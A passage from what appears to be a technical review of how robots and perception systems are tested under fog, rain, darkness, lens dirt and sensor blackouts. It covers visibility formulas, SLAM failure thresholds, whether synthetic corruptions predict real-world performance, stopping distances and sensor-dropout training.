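C₀ is the contrast close up, which is 1 for a black object. At d = V the exponential is 0.02, since 3.912 is the natural logarithm of 50. Visibility is therefore the distance at which a black object keeps 2% of its contrast. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, the object keeps 46% of its contrast at 10 metres and 14% at 25.

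At level 5, the fog in ImageNet-C leaves 25% of the contrast everywhere in the image, regardless of how far away objects are. By SAL's formula, an object 10 metres away has that contrast when visibility is 28 metres, and an object 100 metres away has it when visibility is 282 metres. An ImageNet-C image showing both objects therefore doesn't match any single visibility.

### Searching for the point of failure

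A unit such as the metre also lets testers find the visibility at which a system fails, though fixed levels locate it only roughly. For a combination of night and fog, Hefny and colleagues set visibility at 200, 50, 20 and 10 metres. They tested ORB-SLAM3, a widely used program that tracks distinctive points such as corners from image to image, on a 200-frame drive from KITTI, a set of recordings made by a car. Its typical position error was 0.13 metres on the original images and 0.21 metres at 50 metres of visibility. At 20 metres of visibility the error was 30 metres, and at 10 metres the program lost track completely. The failure therefore begins between 50 and 20 metres, and an operator who set the limit at 50 might keep the vehicle parked in fog it could handle.

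SAL narrows the gap by repeated halving. The tester chooses a range (here 10 to 200 metres), a limit on the error (1.5 metres) and a tolerance (5 metres). SAL tests both ends of the range, then the midpoint, and keeps whichever half has a pass at one end and a failure at the other. With midpoints rounded down to whole metres, this rule gives eight trials, at 10, 200, 105, 57, 33, 21, 27 and 24 metres. Hefny and colleagues put the number for a step-by-step sweep at 37.

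The error was 0.304 metres when visibility was 24 metres and 28.255 metres when visibility was 21 metres. The images hardly changed. A black object 10 metres away keeps 20% of its contrast in the first case and 16% in the second, according to the fog formula. The program's error rose 93-fold because point tracking tends to work until too few points remain, and then the estimated path can end up far from the true one.

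The same search can be applied to the proportion of frames affected. Photo-SLAM, another of the seven programs tested, had an error of 0.219 metres on an indoor recording with 45% of frames missing, and lost tracking when 47% were missing.

These boundaries are less exact than they look. Each error is an average of three runs, and an average of 28 metres could come from three bad runs or from one terrible run and two good ones. The boundaries also apply to one program on one stretch of road, and would probably shift on a street with more signs and kerbs near the car. Position error doesn't measure safety either, since an error of 1.5 metres may be harmless in an empty field and fatal on a narrow bridge. Testers could run the same search with a cost limit instead of an error limit, but they would need many episodes at each visibility to estimate the average cost.

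Halving also assumes that there is only one boundary. If ORB-SLAM3 had failed at 80 metres and recovered at 60, the search would have missed it, because it tested nothing between 57 and 105 metres. A few extra trials on the passing side would reduce this risk.

### Combined disturbances

Rain usually comes with dark skies and dirty lenses, and SAL can apply several effects to the same images. The table shows the increase in position error on the KITTI drive compared with clean images, with rain of 200 millimetres per hour and 150 specks of dirt on the lens.

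| Program | Rain | Dirt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORB-SLAM3 | 31% | 1% | 45% |
| S3PO-GS | 23% | 33% | 243% |
| GigaSLAM | 189% | 2% | 283% |

In every row, the combination does more harm than the two separate increases added together, and for S3PO-GS it does more than four times as much.

Two disturbances that a program tolerates separately can make it fail together, because each uses up some of its spare capacity. Suppose a program finds 200 points in a clean image and needs at least 50 to work out its position. Rain alone hides 60% of them and leaves 80, and dirt alone hides half and leaves 100, so the program still works in either case. If both are present and hide points independently, only 40 remain and the program fails. Shi and colleagues' walking robot behaved similarly, staying upright under each single disturbance but falling under every pair.

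Combining two corruptions sometimes adds little to the error that the worse one causes alone. On an indoor recording, dirt raised ORB-SLAM3's error by 484% and a cracked lens raised it by 1,564%, while the two together raised it by 1,620%. Hefny and colleagues report no separate results for night or for fog, so we can't tell how much each contributes to their night-fog boundary. ORB-SLAM3 might do much better at 21 metres of visibility in daylight.

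Testing every combination is impractical. ImageNet-C has 15 corruptions at five levels each, which makes 75 single tests but 2,625 tests of pairs. A sensible selection starts with disturbances that tend to occur together, such as heavy rain and a lens dirtied by spray from a lorry ahead.

### When a higher level is easier

Difficulty can also fall as severity rises. In the indoor recording, dirt on the lens cut the average number of matched points from 207 to 115, but the program followed points for an average of 121 frames, up from 106 on clean images. A tester who measured only how long the points lasted would have concluded that dirt helps. Hefny and colleagues suggest that the dirt covered parts of the image where the points were weak anyway.

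Another reason is that agents can react to what they observe. For instance, the clean-trained robot in Wisniewski and colleagues' maze mostly stopped in the large noise zone. A milder corruption might have left the readings plausible enough for the robot to keep driving. Collisions could then be most frequent at middle severity levels, and a test at only the highest level would make the robot look safe.

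The task may become impossible at the highest severity level. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for image models, leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C because the corruption often hides the object the model should recognise. This makes sense for a classifier, which can only be right or wrong, but it would remove a useful test for a robot, which still has to choose an action when it can't see.

### What a physical unit leaves open

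Visibility in metres has more than one definition. SAL's constant is based on the assumption that the smallest contrast people can detect is 2%, the value that the physicist Koschmieder proposed in 1924. According to the World Meteorological Organization's guide *Measurement of Visibility*, other proposals range from 0.8% to 20%, and the official measure uses 5%, which changes the constant from 3.9 to 3.0. Automatic weather stations in Britain also use 5%, according to the Met Office's *How we measure visibility*. Fog that SAL labels 24 metres would therefore read about 18 metres on a weather station's sensor. An operator who applied the 24-metre limit directly to the sensor would err on the safe side, stopping the robot sooner than necessary.

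The fog formula is also meant for daylight. WMO notes that it requires uniform light along the whole line of sight. At night, a car's headlights light up only the fog just in front of it, and the lamps of other vehicles may stay visible when their bodywork does not. WMO gives a different law for lamps, whose visibility also depends on their brightness. SAL makes its night scenes by repainting daytime images with a neural network, and uses the daylight formula for the fog. The "24 metres" in the night-fog result is a setting of that formula, and a driver on a real road at night might see much further or much less far.

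SAL also needs the distance to everything in the image, which it often has to estimate. If it estimates that a car 20 metres away is at 22 metres, the car's rendered contrast in fog with 24-metre visibility falls from 3.8% to 2.8%. Rain is even harder to render, and the WMO advises caution in applying its visibility formula to rain or snow.

Some settings have units but are physically doubtful. SAL's strongest motion blur assumes a car at 120 kilometres per hour and an exposure of 100 milliseconds, during which the car travels 3.3 metres. A camera that takes 30 frames a second can expose each frame for at most 33 milliseconds. The dirt setting is a count of specks, which means little without their size and position.

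Two conditions can also match on a physical scale but differ greatly in difficulty. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested programs that look for missing people in drone images. At the highest of its three severity levels, simulated smoke and dust left almost the same overall contrast and blocked almost the same share of the light. But the YOLOv11 detector found 39% of the people through the smoke and 6% through the dust. The dust was brown and had coarse grains near the lens, and the contrast figure reflects neither property.

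The effect of a severity level also depends on the size of the image. Vinaykumar and Kamasani scale motion blur to the width of the frame, so the same level smears a point over 100 pixels in one dataset and 16 in the other. Most of the people in both datasets are roughly 30 to 100 pixels across, so the blur is as long as the largest of them in the first dataset and about half as long as the smallest in the second. Vinaykumar and Kamasani chose their levels to run from mild to severe without fitting them to measurements from real fires or storms, and they do not claim that any level matches a particular event.

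## Do synthetic corruptions predict behaviour in real bad conditions?

Few studies compare a simulated corruption with the real condition it imitates, and those that do come mainly from computer vision, where programs process recorded images but don't control anything. In these studies, synthetic corruptions predict fairly well which programs cope better with real snow, and perhaps rain. They are much less reliable for fog and darkness, and they don't predict how large the errors will be.

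### What a stand-in has to preserve

A synthetic corruption can match a real condition in the absolute error it causes, in how it ranks systems, or in how it makes them fail, and each kind of match needs its own test. If the absolute error matches, a robot that misses 8% of pedestrians in simulated fog also misses about 8% in real fog. If only the ranking matches, the robot that does better in simulated fog also does better in real fog, but both may do far worse there than in simulation. If the way of failing matches, a robot that stops in simulated fog, for example, also stops in real fog instead of driving on.

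A developer choosing between two programs needs only the ranking. An operator deciding whether a vehicle may drive in fog needs the absolute error.

Robot arms can perform very differently in simulation and reality, even without any corruption. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) compared matching episodes in simulation and on a real arm. Every policy succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points, although comparisons between policies carried over to the real arm. Of the 67 pairs of episodes with different outcomes, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only in reality. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real results for picking up objects, but the correlation could be that high even if simulation overestimated every success rate.

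According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a simulated test can create false confidence if the simulation is easier than reality, or false alarms if it is harder. False alarms lead engineers to look for faults that the real vehicle doesn't have.

### Real snow, fog and night in ACDC

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether the ImageNet-C corruptions predict how segmentation networks perform in real bad conditions. These networks label every pixel of an image as road, car, pedestrian and so on. All of them were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images taken in ordinary weather. The researchers tested each network on Cityscapes images with 15 synthetic corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, which pairs driving images taken in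 fog, rain, snow and at night with images of the same places in normal conditions.

The score was the mean intersection over union. For each class, this is the number of pixels that both the network and the human annotators gave that label, divided by the number that either gave it. The results are then averaged over the classes. Agnihotri and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the networks' scores under synthetic corruptions and their scores in real bad conditions. A correlation of 1 means the paired scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

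| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

In a straight-line fit, networks' results on synthetic snow account for about 75% of the variation in their results in real snow, while their results on synthetic brightness account for 7% of the variation at night. These shares are the squares of the correlations. If the 26 combinations of network parts that the paper lists for Cityscapes are treated as independent data points, the 95% range for the correlation is about 0.7 to 0.9 for snow and −0.1 to 0.6 for night. Many of the networks are closely related, so the true uncertainty is larger.

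The result for night was poor because the brightness corruption in ImageNet-C makes images lighter, so the test compared the networks' scores on washed-out daylight images with their scores in the dark. Real night scenes also have headlights, deep shadows and grain. The fog corruption ignores distance, which probably explains part of its weak result.

### Why a good average can hide a bad proxy

Oddly, synthetic frost predicts performance in real fog better than synthetic fog does. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and real fog may affect networks in similar ways. Another likely reason is that some networks are generally better than others, so results on almost any two tests correlate positively. Averaging over 15 corruptions and four real conditions strengthens this effect, because the peculiarities of each condition partly cancel out. The overall figure of 0.759 can therefore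 be high even though the synthetic stand-in for night is nearly useless as a predictor.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall figure that researchers don't need to collect real images of bad conditions. That is reasonable for someone who wants a good all-round network, but the paper's figures for fog and night are evidence against it for anyone choosing a network for a delivery robot that works after dark.

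A correlation across networks also doesn't measure how far synthetic scores are from real ones. Suppose three networks score 70, 65 and 60 in synthetic fog and 50, 40 and 30 in real fog. The correlation is exactly 1, but if a robot needs a score of at least 55 to drive safely, all three networks pass in synthetic fog and fail in real fog.

A deployed robot usually runs just one of these networks, and its operator wants to know how much that network's performance falls as fog thickens. That requires scores for the same network at several densities of real fog. The study compared different networks at a single synthetic severity, so it can't provide those scores.

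Researchers could run a stricter test with ACDC by adding synthetic fog to the normal-weather image of a street and comparing the result with the real foggy image of the same street. Agnihotri and colleagues corrupted Cityscapes images instead, so their synthetic and real images came from different cameras and streets.

### Finding a position by camera

A program that tracks a vehicle's position carries errors from one image to the next, unlike a segmentation network, which treats each image separately. *Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) tested three such tracking programs, each using a single camera. ORB-SLAM2, a forerunner of ORB-SLAM3, follows distinctive points by fixed rules. The other two are learned trackers. DPVO follows small patches through the most recent frames, while DROID-SLAM compares whole images and can correct the entire path afterwards.

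They made 115 corrupted variants of one KITTI route, using 23 effects at five severity levels:

- 13 image-space effects, such as noise, blur and brightness, which take no account of distance
- 7 geometry-aware effects, such as fog and rain, which use depth or other scene structure where it matters
- 3 compound effects, which combine a change of contrast with brightness, fog or rain

The main measure was the typical distance between the estimated and true positions. Because one camera can't reveal the scale of a scene, the researchers first rescaled, rotated and shifted each estimated path to fit the true one as closely as possible.

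A tester's choice between the two learned trackers, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, would have depended on the type of corruption used. DPVO had the smaller error in 30 of the 43 simple image-space settings with results for both trackers. DROID-SLAM had the smaller error in all 33 geometry-aware settings and in 14 of the 15 compound ones.

The programs also failed in different ways. ORB-SLAM2 returned a usable path in 37 of 63 image-space runs, 15 of 23 geometry-aware runs and 10 of 15 compound runs. The two learned trackers always returned a path, but it was often more than 100 metres off under the geometry-aware and compound effects. A silent failure like this is harder to handle safely than a lost signal. Averaging the error over completed runs would leave out ORB-SLAM2's worst cases but include those of the learned trackers.

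Higher severity didn't always make the task harder. In geometry-aware rain, DROID-SLAM's error fell from 111.9 metres at severity level 1 to 87.9 metres at level 5.

For the real conditions, Thomas and colleagues used four recordings from 4Seasons, a dataset of car drives in different seasons, weather and light. The reference recording was made on a cloudy afternoon. The table shows which tracker had the smaller error in each of the other three, and by how many metres.

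| Real recording | Synthetic stand-in | Better on synthetic data | Better on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy afternoon | Rain and contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 17.96 | DROID-SLAM, by 16.40 |
| Cloudy winter morning | Fog and contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 2.27 | DROID-SLAM, by 5.15 |
| Cloudy evening | Brightness and contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 5.51 | DPVO, by 10.85 |

The ranking carried over in two cases out of three, which is weak evidence because a coin toss would get at least two of three right half the time. All three synthetic corruptions also favoured DROID-SLAM, so a tester who ignored them and always chose DROID-SLAM would have done just as well. Fog may also be a poor stand-in for a cloudy winter morning, which isn't necessarily foggy.

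The evening case also complicates the idea that more elaborate corruptions are better proxies. Applied separately, the plain brightness and contrast effects favoured DPVO at every severity tested, and DPVO was the better tracker in the real evening. The two effects combined favoured DROID-SLAM, as did the geometry-aware low-light effect. DPVO's errors ranked the five severity levels in the same order under the combination and the low-light effect, so agreement between simulations does not show that they favour the right tracker.

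Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that one synthetic route and one run per setting can't show how much the results vary. The real recordings also differed from the synthetic ones in route, camera and motion. The streets, rather than the light, could have caused the reversal in the evening result, since even on clean KITTI data DPVO did better on one route and DROID-SLAM on another. Adding synthetic rain to the cloudy 4Seasons recording and comparing it with the rainy one would at least keep the camera the same.

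SubT-MRS would allow a similar comparison for mobile robots. It contains lidar as well as camera recordings from wheeled, legged and flying robots in tunnels, caves and other difficult places.

### Lidar in artificial fog and rain

Researchers can't schedule real fog, so much of the lidar evidence comes from fog chambers. *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) describes a 30-metre facility at the French institute CEREMA, with instruments that measure visibility from 5 to 1,000 metres. The facility can produce fog with small or large droplets, which *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019) used to compare sensors.

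Haider, Pigniczki and colleagues (2023), in *A Methodology to Model the Rain and Fog Effect*, built a lidar simulation and checked it against a real lidar in an artificial-rain facility in Japan and a fog facility in Germany. The simulation calculates how each droplet scatters the laser light, then passes the returning light through a model of the sensor's detector and electronics. The results matched the measurements well, provided the simulated and real rain had the same mix of drop sizes.

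The sensor's electronics matter because a droplet that reflects light often raises the background noise instead of creating a false point, and the noise then hides dark objects near the sensor. Software that only scatters extra points through a clean scan simulates obstacles that aren't there, but leaves out the more dangerous error of missing a real one.

Artificial rain does not always reproduce real rain accurately. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from two test sites. CARISSMA, in Germany, delivered about 31 millimetres per hour when set to 50, and CEREMA's platform delivered about 139 when set to 175. In another experiment the paper cites, the number of lidar points on a target fell as the rain intensified but partly recovered at 120 millimetres per hour. The experimenters attributed the recovery to changes in the nozzles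 and in the size and spread of the drops.

Xia and colleagues propose three checks for a path through artificial rain. The drops should have realistic sizes and speeds, the path should correspond to a stable real rainfall rate, and the lidar should respond as it does in real rain. They took measurements at 45 points in a rain field of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and compared these with about 10,000 samples of real rain. The two paths they preferred corresponded to 11.5 and 8.3 millimetres per hour, and their drops scored 0.43 and 0.46 for realism, where 1 is a perfect match.

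Chambers are also small. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) points out that an earlier fog model aimed only to reproduce measurements from a 30-metre chamber, whereas a car on a main road has to detect obstacles much further away. For cameras, *SynFog* (2024) used a glass box 1.5 metres long. As the fog thickened, images from a simulation of the whole imaging process followed the trend of the real images, but images made with the standard scattering formula, the type Hefny and colleagues' SAL software uses, did not.

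Outdoor recordings avoid these problems, but researchers can't control the conditions. For *S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a car with a camera, a lidar and two radars covered about 700 kilometres around Beijing in snow, fog, tunnels and strong light. Wang and colleagues then used four existing programs to corrupt clear-weather recordings to imitate the same conditions. The simulated scenes looked noticeably different from the real ones. The simulated benchmarks also leave out the way real snow covers parked cars and freezes onto sensors.

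There is some sign that lidar rankings carry over from simulated to real conditions. *Towards Explicit Geometry-Reflectance Collaboration for Generalized LiDAR Segmentation in Adverse Weather* (2025) presents a method that beat the previous best on both SemanticSTF, which has real bad-weather scans, and SemanticKITTI-C, which is simulated. But this is only one method, and it may just be better in general, like the stronger networks in the ACDC study.

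A camera can't take an image through a clean lens and a dirty one at the same moment. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) gives this as the reason engineers at the car-parts maker Valeo used a neural network to add dirt to clean images. *TiledSoilingNet* (2020) mentions researchers who got around the problem by dripping water onto one camera lens and keeping a second lens clean. Such pairs can show whether synthetic dirt changes an image as real dirt does, but not whether a robot would drive safely with either.

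### Evidence from robots in motion

There is little evidence from closed-loop tests, in which the robot's actions determine what it observes next. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real tests of automated driving, and only 61 reported more than one kind of measure, such as sensor realism together with driving behaviour or safety. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) reviews robots that search for objects indoors and finds that their robustness in the real world is largely unverified.

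In the most substantial hardware comparison, *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021), three neural networks used camera images to steer a 1:16 scale car around an 11-metre track and a simulated copy of the car around a simulated copy of the track. The cars drove at up to 1.4 metres per second, without traffic. The researchers applied 19 corruptions to the live images at five severity levels, and each network drove one lap of each track for every corruption and level. This gave 285 pairs of laps. They scored each lap from 0 for a clean lap to 15 for leaving the track in the first sector without returning.

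The two cars had the same score in 165 pairs (58%). The real car did worse in 76 (27%) and the simulated car in 44 (15%). Some of the matching scores were to be expected, because each car left the track for good in more than half of its laps.

| Corruption | Laps per car | Simulated car left the track for good | Real car left the track for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 39 | 41 |
| Blur | 75 | 36 | 57 |
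| Weather | 60 | 50 | 49 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 21 | 36 |
| Compression and lower resolution | 45 | 6 | 8 |

The totals are close for noise, weather and image quality, but blur and changes of light did much more harm to the real car than to the simulated one. A plausible reason is that real images already contain some blur and uneven light, which the simulator left out, so the software made an existing problem worse.

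Success in simulation often gave false confidence. Among 86 settings in which the simulated car completed its lap without leaving the track, the real car ran off in 25, and in 21 of those it couldn't recover. Stocco and colleagues found that repeating on the real car only the half of the settings in which the simulated car's network had been most uncertain would still have caught 21 of the 25 failures.

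The simulator underestimated the harm from ordinary corruption but overestimated the harm from deliberate attacks on the images. Of 36 attack settings, 16 did more harm in simulation than on the real car, and none did less.

The experiment used synthetic corruptions for both the simulated and the real car, and even the fog in the real camera's images was added by software. The results therefore show how well a simulated car stands in for a real one, but not whether the fog is realistic. The two cars also used separately trained networks, so some of the differences may come from training.

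Newer hardware checks often have the same design and fewer trials. In *NavTrust*, Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) tested seven navigation programs in simulation and two of them on a wheeled robot in a laboratory. With clean images, both programs reached the goal in 25 steps. When the images were dark and noisy, or sometimes black, the program that used only the colour camera failed, while the one that also used depth took 50 and 52 steps. Programs with depth data also generally coped better with damaged colour images in simulation. But the paper gives only one step count per condition and no collision figures. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) tested a robot arm in "poor light" by halving the pixel values in software, both in simulation and on the real arm.

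Other studies include a real disturbance but no simulated version to compare it with. The wheeled robot in *Don't Fool Me Twice* faced real infrared overexposure, while the paper's simulation tested physical disturbances such as wind. *Bootstrap Perception Under Hardware Depth Failure for Indoor Robot Navigation* (2026) recorded a depth camera failing on polished floors and glass walls, but a person was steering, and the software processed the recordings later.

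Two studies described earlier come closer to a direct test. Shi and colleagues' walking robot had the same breaking point in simulation and on hardware, although software injected the orientation errors in both cases. Sawant and colleagues' drone was tested with simulated and real gaps in its depth images, but it made too few real flights to check the simulated crash rate.

Hardware tests can also reveal a corruption that nobody thought to simulate. *RAIBO-Wagon* (2026) describes a legged robot that tows a wagon. The wagon blocked part of the robot's lidar view, so the software removed that part of the scan from its map, and sometimes removed real obstacles with it. The planner therefore relied on raw lidar data, which arrived late. Its models had never been trained on stale data, and the paper identifies this as the main cause of the planning failures.

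## What should a safe agent do when its sensors cannot be trusted?

Most robustness benchmarks reward an agent for finishing its task despite corrupted observations. This is fair only if the agent can still get the information it needs from the remaining data, because otherwise it can finish only by guessing.

### The limit set by information

Suppose a delivery robot's only camera sends a pure white image, and a person may or may not be standing in the robot's path. The image, the robot's other data and its earlier observations are the same in both cases. If the policy drives on with probability p given this image, it finishes a share p of the runs with a clear path and hits the person in a share p of the others. More training can change p, but it can't make the two shares differ. If a person is there in one run out of 100, a policy that always drives on finishes 99% of its runs, so a benchmark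 that counts only success will rank it above a policy that always stops.

Most corruptions leave some information. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, prove a bound that covers these cases too. Scale the reward to run from 0 to 1, and let q be the highest expected reward the robot can get without any sensor, by following a fixed plan. Let I be the mutual information between the observation and the true state, which measures in bits how much the observation narrows down the state. For a single decision, the best possible expected reward p then satisfies:

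p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I

The left side is zero when p = q and grows as p rises above q, so with no information the best policy does no better than the fixed plan. Suppose an obstacle is equally likely to be on the left or the right of a corridor, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for choosing the free side. Without a sensor, it chooses correctly half the time. If a degraded sensor supplies 0.1 bits of information, no policy can choose correctly more than about 68% of the time, however large its network. Majumdar and colleagues extend the bound to many steps and to policies that use every earlier observation.

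The bound also depends on the task. If a fixed plan works well, losing a sensor has little effect on performance. *The Value of Sensory Information to a Robot* withheld observations from trained agents for varying lengths of time and found that sensing was rarely critical in many commonly studied tasks. *MEMBOT* (2025) reports that a robot policy with memory closed a drawer in more than 60% of attempts even when only half its observations arrived. The same method pressed a handle in fewer than 10% of attempts unless more than 65% of observations arrived. In *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (2025), doubling the rate of missing observations from 35% to 70% lowered success on a group of hard tasks only from 48.4% to 46.2%. A good result in a blackout test therefore means little unless the tester also shows that the task needs the sensor, for example by running a fixed plan for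 comparison.

An agent's need for a sensor can also change during a task. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) blacked out the wrist camera of a simulated robot arm controlled by the model π0.5. The arm succeeded in 21% of episodes when the blackout began at the start, and in 77% when it began after the gripper had closed.

A fair pass mark has to depend on the information the agent still has. The agent should finish the task if it can do so safely. Otherwise, it should reach a safe state, and the tester should count that as a pass.

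### Stopping distance and blackout length

A robot that loses its camera still remembers how much space was clear in the last good image. It can stop within that space if its stopping distance is short enough. For speed v, reaction time t and braking deceleration a, the distance is:

d = vt + v² / (2a)

A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second that reacts after 0.5 seconds and brakes at 1 metre per second squared travels 0.75 metres before braking and 1.125 metres while braking, for a total stopping distance of 1.875 metres. If D metres were clear when the blackout began, the robot can keep its speed for (D − d)/v seconds before it has to begin this stop, where d is the total stopping distance and v is the speed.

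| Speed (m/s) | Stopping distance (m) | Time before it must begin to stop, 3 m clear (s) | Same, 5 m clear (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 5.25 | 9.25 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.875 | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second with 5 metres clear ahead can drive through a two-second sensor blackout. In a ten-second blackout it would cover 15 metres, so it has to stop. If it slows to 0.5 metres per second as soon as it reacts, it can keep moving for about seven seconds in total before it must begin to stop.

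These figures hold only if nothing else moves. The robot takes two seconds to stop from 1.5 metres per second, and in that time a person walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.8 metres. The robot would then need almost 4.7 metres of clear space. The robot's memory won't include anyone who steps out of a side door during the blackout.

Stopping can be dangerous. Another driver may run into a car that stops in its lane in fog, and a robot that halts on a road crossing stays in the path of traffic. A walking robot may not be able to stop safely without its sensors. *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust to Sensor Failure* (Peri, Pandit and colleagues, 2024) describes a shin sensor failure on Cassie, a two-legged robot. Cutting the motor power while Cassie was squatting made it topple. For such a robot, the safe fallback is to keep balancing, which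 requires a policy that works without the lost sensor.

### What memory and other sensors can supply

In *When Sensors Fail*, Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026) tested whether memory helps four simulated robots that run, hop or walk cope with sensor failure. Sensors could fail alone or in groups, as sensors sharing a power line would. A transformer, a network that can look back at individual recent observations, had the highest median reward in all four tasks. Networks that compress the past into a running summary often did no better than one without memory. When every sensor worked, the network without memory frequently did best.

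The outages were very short, however. At each step, a working sensor group failed with a probability of 55% and a failed group recovered with a probability of 90%. Each sensor was therefore down about 39% of the time, but a group outage lasted only 1.1 steps on average. The policies also received a list of the missing inputs. The experiment is good evidence that memory can bridge brief, frequent outages, but not that it can bridge a ten-second blackout.

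Vogt-Lowell and colleagues also prove a bound on the average loss of reward:

expected loss ≤ L_Q L_π / (1 − γ) · Σᵢ (1 − uᵢ) hᵢ

Here uᵢ is the share of time that sensor i works, hᵢ is the average size of its reading, and γ is the discount factor. L_π measures how sharply the policy's output changes with its observations, and L_Q measures how sharply future reward changes with the action. The bound depends only on each sensor's total down-time, so it is the same for many short outages as for a few long ones. Long outages widen the range of possible losses around the average, and the largest losses matter most for safety. The proof also assumes that a small change in the action changes future reward only slightly, which is doubtful when a robot is about to hit something.

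A second sensor can supply information that memory can't. The network that Sawant and colleagues built for their drone uses the greyscale image to reconstruct missing depth. When half the depth image was missing, the network's average squared error on test images was only 35% higher than with complete depth. The reconstruction was still not good enough for the drone to fly safely among 20 obstacles.

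The remaining sensors may also make a failure less harmful without preventing it. Suh and colleagues tested a real robot arm that had to put a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition. With the wrist camera blacked out, the arm failed every time, whether or not the controller received joint data. But with joint data, the arm typically stayed at least 0.167 radians from its joint limits, compared with 0.007 radians without it.

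### Training with sensors removed

Sensor dropout randomly hides some of a policy's inputs during training, so the policy learns to act without them. *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017) introduced it for navigation. Policies trained this way coped better with sensor failures but did slightly worse in training with perfect sensors. *From Faults to Features* later applied a similar masking method to pretraining, before a model learns a specific task.

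Peri and colleagues give the policy a flag for each joint sensor, set to 1 if the sensor works and 0 if it has failed, and leave out images from failed cameras. They tested this on a real Cassie robot by disabling up to four sensors on joints without motors. The standard policy, which received zeros in place of the missing readings, fell over when either shin sensor was missing. The retrained policy kept walking with all four missing, covering 2.4 metres in 7.65 seconds. That is about a quarter faster than commanded, but the standard policy with healthy sensors walked almost as fast. Each result is an average of only two trials.

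Peri and colleagues also tried estimating the missing readings from the ten previous states, but in simulation this did worse than sensor dropout. They suspect that the errors compound, because a wrong estimate can move the robot into unfamiliar positions, where the next estimate is worse.

Training with sensor noise helps partly by teaching a policy not to rely on inputs it doesn't need. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) describes a simulated robot with one sensor that carried no useful information. A policy trained without noise was still highly sensitive to that sensor's value, but a policy trained by the same algorithm with noise on that input learned to ignore it.

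Without such training, a faulty sensor can be worse than none. *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (2026) compares robot-arm policies trained on complete depth images with colour-only policies. When the depth images had as many holes as a real camera's, two of the three depth policies did 14 and 27 percentage points worse than their colour-only counterparts. The third did slightly worse, but the difference could be due to chance. The policies had learned in training how much to rely on depth and didn't adjust when it became unreliable.

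Peri and colleagues say their method requires that the robot already knows which sensors have failed and that the others are sufficient for the task. Identifying the failed sensors is itself a hard problem, and the second requirement is not met in a full blackout. As with the maze robots, higher success can come with more harm. When Suh and colleagues trained arm controllers on camera blackouts, success rose in some conditions, but unintended contact rose in others.

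### Rejecting surprising input

Zollicoffer and colleagues offer a way to find the bad sensor. Their world model forms a belief about the present state before the new data arrive, p(z | h), and another after receiving them, q(z | h, x). Here h is the model's summary of the past, x the new data and z the state. The surprise is the difference between the two beliefs:

surprise = KL[ q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h) ]

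KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the beliefs agree. The agent computes the surprise for each input alone and ranks the inputs. It then removes them one at a time, starting with the most surprising, and keeps the combination with the lowest surprise. For seven inputs this takes 14 calculations, compared with 128 for trying every combination.

An agent with a single camera has no other sensor to switch to. It rejects an image when the error in the world model's reconstruction is more than five standard deviations above the average for normal driving. If these errors followed a bell curve, the agent would wrongly reject about one uncorrupted image in 3.5 million. If they followed some other distribution, the rate could be as high as one in 26.

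After rejecting an image, the agent acts on the world model's prediction until it accepts another one. The prediction drifts over time. If the model overestimates the speed of a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second by 5%, the predicted position is 7.5 centimetres off after one second and 75 centimetres off after ten. When the agent accepts a new image, it resets its internal state to match. This corrects the drift, but the correction may come too late to prevent a collision. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that a car could pull over while it relies on predictions, but they did not test this.

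A detector trained on one kind of fault may fail on others. In one comparison of detectors, an image classifier trained to recognise Gaussian noise was used to choose which images to reject. With 75% of frames corrupted, the agent's average score was 572 under Gaussian noise, −466 under brightness jitter and −578 under glare. When images were rejected based on surprise instead, the scores were 242, 72 and 100, respectively. Scores varied widely between runs, but the classifier's failures on jitter and glare are too large to overlook.

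The single-camera test could also miss a frozen picture of an empty road. The model redraws each image without using its memory, so the error measures whether the image looks normal, not whether it fits the preceding ones. The single-camera driving experiments didn't include frozen frames. Measuring surprise against memory could catch some of them, but a child who runs out from behind a parked car is also surprising, and an agent that rejects that image would discard the observation it needs to avoid the child.

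### Restoring the image

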